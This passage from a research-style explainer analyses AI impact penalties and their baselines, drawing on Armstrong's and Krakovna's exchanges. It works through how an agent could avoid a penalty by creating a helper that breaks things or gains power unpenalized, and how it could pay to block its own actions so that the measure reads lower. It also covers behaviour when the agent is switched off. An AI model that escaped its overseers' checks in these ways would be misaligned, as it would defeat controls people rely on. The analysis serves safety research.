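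Offsetting reappears inside the window. Suppose the vase on the conveyor belt, whose rescue earns 50 points, would otherwise break before the window ends. If the program compares only the final states, leaving the vase safe is worth $50 - \beta$ and putting it back to break is worth 50, so the agent puts it back for any positive $\beta$. Harm that occurs after the window ends can also escape the penalty. An agent could put another vase on the belt just before the end, and that vase would break in the next window's baseline too.

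Naiff and Goel think this compromise may be desirable, because the window gives the agent a reason to close a door it has opened. They consider unwanted offsetting less serious over a short period, because over a long one other people may have made decisions that depend on the change. That is a good reason to avoid reversing old changes, but it does little to protect the rescued vase, which the agent can destroy within a few steps. A short window limits which changes the agent has a reason to undo, but it doesn't limit the damage done by undoing them.

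### If someone switches the agent off

A no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step, so a rollout of no-ops predicts what would happen if someone switched the agent off immediately after its action and left it off. In that situation, the strange assumption that the agent stops after one action is accurate. For example, jumping with a vase is risky if the robot could lose power in mid-air.

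In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post that proposed AUP, Turner treated this as an advantage. He wanted an impact measure to penalize any plan that would do great damage if someone disabled the agent halfway through. AUP's long-term penalty compares futures in which the agent acts and then waits, so he argued that shutting the agent down should cause no more impact than the penalty allows. Replacing the no-ops with the agent's own policy would remove this protection, because each step would look safe as long as the agent intended to finish the plan.

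Turner illustrates the point with a gridworld called Beware of Dog, in which the agent must reach a goal without running over a dog. The planning agent doesn't enter the dog's path until near the end of its plan. If it entered earlier, the penalty would include the consequences of stopping there. Turner reports an early prediction that AUP agents would avoid plans in which a lapse would be harmful, even if the completed plan was harmless.

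The agent's timing also shows that this protection extends only as far as the rollout does. The agent enters the dog's path once so little of the plan remains that waiting there brings no penalty. Beyond the end of the plan, the measure is again calculated as if the agent makes the best possible use of its time, which could include getting out of the way. If someone switched the agent off just after it entered, it would stay in the dog's path.

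Inaction rollouts also treat an interruption as certain. If the robot lost power during one jump in a thousand, it would break about one vase per thousand jumps, but each jump incurs nearly the full penalty for a broken vase. A designer could weight the inaction rollout by the chance of an interruption and give the agent's own policy the remaining weight. That would bring back the circularity, and the chance would be hard to estimate. People are more likely to switch an agent off when it is doing something alarming, so its average interruption rate may understate the risk for the actions that matter most.

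For some machines, the designer could make interruption safer. If switching off a self-driving car started a simple controller that slowed it down and pulled over, the same controller could define the no-op. The baseline at a bend would then contain a stopped car instead of a wreck, and rollouts would still predict what happens when someone switches the agent off. Naiff and Goel say the problem arises in any task where a sudden interruption does harm. A fallback controller solves the problem only if it works from every state the agent might reach, including halfway through a jump.

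## Two theoretical objections: effects through other agents, and inconsistency over time

Under the stepwise baseline, an idle agent receives no penalty. In February 2020, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that this remains true if the agent has first created a second agent to work on its behalf. Later that year, he argued that impact penalties can also make an agent inconsistent over time, because the agent may benefit from restricting its own later choices. He based both objections on formulas and on gridworlds worked out by hand, not on experiments with trained agents.

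### A helper that keeps working

Suppose an agent creates a helper in state $s_t$ and then takes only the no-op. The helper is now part of the environment, so $I(s)$ includes whatever the helper does next. At every later step the agent's last action was the no-op, and therefore

$$s_{t+1} = I(s_t) = s'_{t+1}, \qquad d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}) = 0.$$

For example, suppose the helper breaks one vase every ten steps until it has broken ten, and the deviation measure counts broken vases. If creating the helper breaks nothing, the total penalty is zero. An agent that broke the same ten vases itself would be penalized $10\beta$.

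*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows that a better deviation measure doesn't help, since any measure gives zero when the two states are the same. Armstrong's test case was "twenty billion questions", a proposal to describe the world with a vast number of variables and penalize changes in their expected values. Even this measure gives zero with the stepwise baseline, though it works as intended with the initial inaction baseline, because the helper doesn't exist in that baseline state and everything the helper changes counts as a difference.

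The stepwise formula treats the helper the same way it treats a person who decides to break a vase in response to what the agent did.

### What rollouts add to the penalty

Krakovna replied in the comments that this is a case of delayed effects, which a one-step comparison misses with or without a helper. With inaction rollouts, the helper keeps working in the rollout that follows its creation but is absent from the baseline rollout, so the agent receives a penalty for creating it.

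In the vase example, the breakages occur at positions 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Averaging over all future steps with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives

$$\beta\,(\gamma^{10} + \gamma^{20} + \dots + \gamma^{100}) \approx 6\beta.$$

Turner and colleagues' comparison at a single position would give zero at $H = 9$, one step before the first vase breaks.

Krakovna also acknowledged a gap. In Armstrong's original example, the auxiliary reward depended on the agent itself pressing a red button, and the helper never went near the button, so the rollouts did not differ in anything that the reward measured. She suggested choosing auxiliary rewards so that any helper would achieve at least one of them. One such reward gives points in every state except the one before the helper is created. If the agent does nothing, the world stays in that state, but a helper would change it.

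Armstrong objected that this requires a general way to identify helpers, a problem he thought might be unsolvable. Krakovna answered that the designer only has to identify the starting state. She is right about her example, but the resulting penalty is small. If the reward is 1 point for each step outside the starting state and $\gamma = 0.996$, the attainable utility is 250 points once the world has left that state. An agent still in the starting state can leave it with its next action, so its attainable utility is already 249. The difference is 1 point, or $0.004\lambda$ after Turner and colleagues' scaling. Any other action that changes the starting state would bring the same penalty.

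### A small penalty may be small enough

Armstrong then replied that a penalty for creating the helper is not sufficient, because the agent compares it with the penalty for doing the job itself. Doing nothing forever would bring no penalty, but a designer who wants useful work sets $\beta$ low enough for the agent to act. Creating a helper could then be the option with the lowest penalty, especially as a capable helper can control its effects on the auxiliary rewards more finely than most ordinary actions allow.

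Krakovna noted that the winding road is an example. An agent that steers round two bends receives a total penalty of $2\beta$ if gains count as well as losses. Suppose it could instead create a helper that drives equally well. The car is intact both in the rollout after the helper's creation, where it arrives, and in the baseline rollout, where it stays parked. If a drivable car is the only source of value, the penalty is zero, although the trip is the same.

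Krakovna agreed that the two penalties have to be compared, and said she had only wanted to show that creating a helper doesn't avoid penalties altogether. Both also agreed that once the agent stops acting, the only comparison that matters is the one made when the helper is created, so the stepwise baseline with rollouts becomes an initial inaction baseline starting at that moment.

### Predictions about things the agent never does

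Armstrong's other answer concerns the formula's counterfactuals, in which the agent waits and then pursues an auxiliary reward. The agent never actually does this. In *(In)action rollouts* (2020), Armstrong argued that the penalty constrains only what would happen if it did. If the helper behaved harmlessly in that case and differently in every other, the prediction would be accurate but would describe a situation that never occurs.

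The argument requires the helper to know which policy the agent is following, which Armstrong states as an extra assumption. The helper also has to know this early enough, because until it does, it has to keep every auxiliary value near its baseline. It may also need to know which auxiliary reward the agent would pursue. Armstrong avoids this possible need by switching to the stricter measure that compares the rollouts position by position. Under that measure, he expects the helper to remain restricted until it can tell that the agent isn't following the rollout policy.

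Krakovna replied that she didn't understand the proposal, and asked in what sense an agent that does nothing forever follows a policy for collecting an auxiliary reward. She also doubted that a helper could keep all the auxiliary values at their baseline levels, for every length of wait, unless it did nothing too. Armstrong answered that the policies for collecting auxiliary rewards are entirely counterfactual, and that the important question is how soon the helper can recognize them. He promised a clearer account.

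That account, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), narrows the claim. If the rollout policy is inaction, the agent actually behaves the same way after creating the helper as it does in the rollout. The helper can't tell the two apart, so it is never completely free of restrictions. The strongest version of the objection therefore applies only where the rollout policy differs from the agent's actual behaviour, which excludes the pure inaction rollouts that Krakovna and colleagues used.

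Krakovna's doubt about matching all the auxiliary values remained unresolved. Its importance depends on the number of values. In Turner and colleagues' early gridworlds, a helper that did useful work would have to leave 30 random values roughly unchanged, but their SafeLife agent had only one auxiliary reward.

### Gains are easier to hide than losses

A penalty on attainable value limits what the agent could do, but for a helper that the agent can't direct, it limits only what the helper actually does. So even if the penalty is meant to keep the agent from gaining some ability, the helper may gain that ability as long as it doesn't use it in a way that changes the auxiliary values.

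A short calculation shows which half of the penalty this weakens. Let $V(s)$ be the most that the agent could achieve for some auxiliary reward, and let $W(s)$ be the most that the agent and helper could achieve if both tried. The pair can do at least as well as the agent alone, so $W(s) \ge V(s)$. With the initial inaction baseline, where the agent can't influence $s'$, it follows that

$$\max\big(V(s') - W(s),\, 0\big) \le \max\big(V(s') - V(s),\, 0\big).$$

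The pair's loss is therefore never larger than the loss for which the agent receives a penalty. For gains the inequality runs the other way:

$$\max\big(W(s) - V(s'),\, 0\big) \ge \max\big(V(s) - V(s'),\, 0\big).$$

Suppose the baseline value is 10, the agent alone can still achieve 10, and the agent and its helper together could achieve 25. The penalty is zero with either difference function, although the pair has gained 15. *Subagents and impact measures* (2020) concludes that a helper lets an agent gain more power than the penalty would otherwise permit, but not lose more.

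Armstrong concluded that helpers undermine AUP much more than they undermine relative reachability. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while AUP also penalizes gains, which a helper can hide. Full AUP passed the off-switch test only because it penalized gains.

### Paying to give up an option

An agent is time-consistent if, in a fixed environment, it has no reason to give anything up to limit its own later choices. Armstrong is concerned that others can exploit inconsistent agents, because whoever controls the limit can demand something for it and give nothing useful in return.

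In his example, a robot earns $r$ points the first time it stands on a blue button. The only auxiliary reward gives $p$ points the first time the robot stands on a red button. When the robot is $n$ steps from the red button, the attainable auxiliary value is $p\gamma^n$, so moving from distance $n$ to distance $m$ brings a penalty of $p\,|\gamma^n - \gamma^m|$.

The robot starts seven steps from the red button. A short route reaches the blue button in eight moves, passes within three steps of the red button and ends seven steps from it. The penalties for the moves toward the red button add up to $p(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$, because the values in between cancel. The moves away from it add the same amount. A long route takes 46 moves and stays between seven and 30 steps from the red button.

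Armstrong then lets the robot block itself from moving south for $n$ turns ($n > 30$) without using up a turn. The red button lies south of the short route. To reach the button now, the robot would have to wait above it until the block ended and then take three steps, so the attainable value is $p\gamma^{n+3}$. Blocking itself incurs a penalty of $p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{n+3})$. The robot can then walk the short route without further penalty, because at each step it could reach the red button equally soon whether it moved or waited.

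The table gives the totals for $r = 2$ and $p = 1$. It includes a shorter block of 12 turns, which is not in Armstrong's example. The reward is discounted but the penalties are not, as in his example.

| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Total at $\gamma = 0.996$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | $r\gamma^8$ | $2p(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$ | 0.36 | 1.905 |
| Long route | $r\gamma^{46}$ | $2p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{30})$ | −0.86 | 1.492 |
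| Block for 31 turns, then short route | $r\gamma^8$ | $p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{34})$ | 0.41 | 1.837 |
| Block for 12 turns, then short route | $r\gamma^8$ | $p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{15})$ | 0.59 | 1.906 |

Armstrong's claim that blocking beats both routes doesn't hold for every discount factor $\gamma$ when the blocks are as long as those he considered. With 31 turns, blocking beats the short route only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.91. At Turner and colleagues' default of 0.996, the robot does better without the block.

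The 12-turn block rescues his conclusion. When the robot reaches the blue button, four turns of the block remain, and the robot would need four moves to get back above the red button anyway. The block is therefore just long enough to prevent further penalties. Compared with the short route, it saves

$$p\,\gamma^3\,(1-\gamma^4)^2\,(2+\gamma^4),$$

which is positive for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The block still pays off if the penalties are discounted too.

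At $\gamma = 0.9$ the robot would give up as much as 0.23 points for this block. Yet the block changes none of its moves, because the robot has no interest in the red button and would never have turned south. Agents with inconsistent preferences usually restrict themselves to stop a later self from doing what it would want to do, whereas this robot rules out only moves that are used to calculate its penalty.

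Inaction rollouts don't remove the incentive. If the program compares the two futures after $H$ idle steps, a block of $12 + H$ turns still has 12 turns left at that point. It therefore brings the same penalty as a 12-turn block does without rollouts, and the program still incurs no other penalties during the walk.

### The cause is inside the deviation measure

Armstrong first presented this as a fault of the stepwise baseline, but his example also works with the starting-state and initial inaction baselines. An idle robot stays seven steps from the red button, so both baselines give a penalty of $p\,|\gamma^7 - \gamma^n|$ whenever the robot is $n$ steps away. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the short route has a total penalty of 0.94, which is more than the reward of 0.86. If the robot kept renewing its block so that four turns remained after every move, it would always be seven turns away from pressing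 the red button, and the penalty would be zero.

Alexander Turner made the same point about other baselines in a comment. Whenever reaching the main goal also makes an auxiliary goal easier, the agent will accept a small loss to limit its later abilities. He thought this could sometimes be desirable, because an agent might make itself powerful in one narrow way instead of in general.

In a follow-up, Armstrong considered two possible causes: that the stepwise baseline resets at every step, or that the penalty contains an optimization over the agent's own actions. He wrote the penalty as a function

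$$f(\mu,\, \mathcal{A},\, s_t,\, s'_t),$$

where $\mu$ is the environment and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions available to the agent. Under the stepwise baseline, $s'_t$ depends only on $s_{t-1}$. If $f$ doesn't depend on $\mathcal{A}$, the penalty is then an ordinary reward that depends on the current and previous states, and the agent gains nothing by shrinking $\mathcal{A}$. Resetting the baseline is therefore not the cause. Attainable utility and reachability do depend on $\mathcal{A}$, because both take a maximum over policies, and a policy can use only the available actions. A count of broken vases has no such maximum, so blocking the robot's way south would leave that penalty unchanged.

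This seems to conflict with the Markov property of the stepwise penalty, since an agent with a Markov reward is normally time-consistent. The example avoids the conflict by treating the block as outside the decision process. A designer could instead add states in which moving south has the same effect as the no-op. The agent would then be consistent by definition but would still steer into one of those states to lower its penalty. Armstrong admitted that the two descriptions are almost completely equivalent, so formal consistency offers little protection in practice.

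A program outside the agent could calculate the auxiliary values as if every original action were still available. Blocking actions would then not reduce the penalty. But the program would also treat a robot with a broken leg as intact, and so miss a real loss of ability. It would have to ignore the agent's promises too. Otherwise, the agent could get heavily penalized actions left out of the calculation by promising never to take them.

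### Which objections depend on the baseline

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* traces both objections to a common cause: the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its future actions, for example by creating a helper that it can't direct. This doesn't explain why the ten broken vases went unpenalized. Counting vases involves no future actions, so that failure comes from the stepwise baseline alone.

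| Problem | Stepwise, one step | Stepwise with inaction rollouts | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper breaks vases, measure counts them | No penalty | One penalty, at the helper's creation | A penalty for as long as the vases differ |
| Helper gains abilities that the agent can't direct, measure uses attainable utility | No penalty for the abilities | No penalty for the abilities | No penalty for the abilities |
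| Agent can lower its penalty by blocking its own actions, measure uses attainable utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent can lower its penalty by blocking its own actions, measure counts vases | No | No | No |

Changing the baseline can fix only the problem in the top row. The problems in the next two rows come from measuring what the agent could do. The designer can avoid them by measuring features of the world instead, but must then list which features matter.
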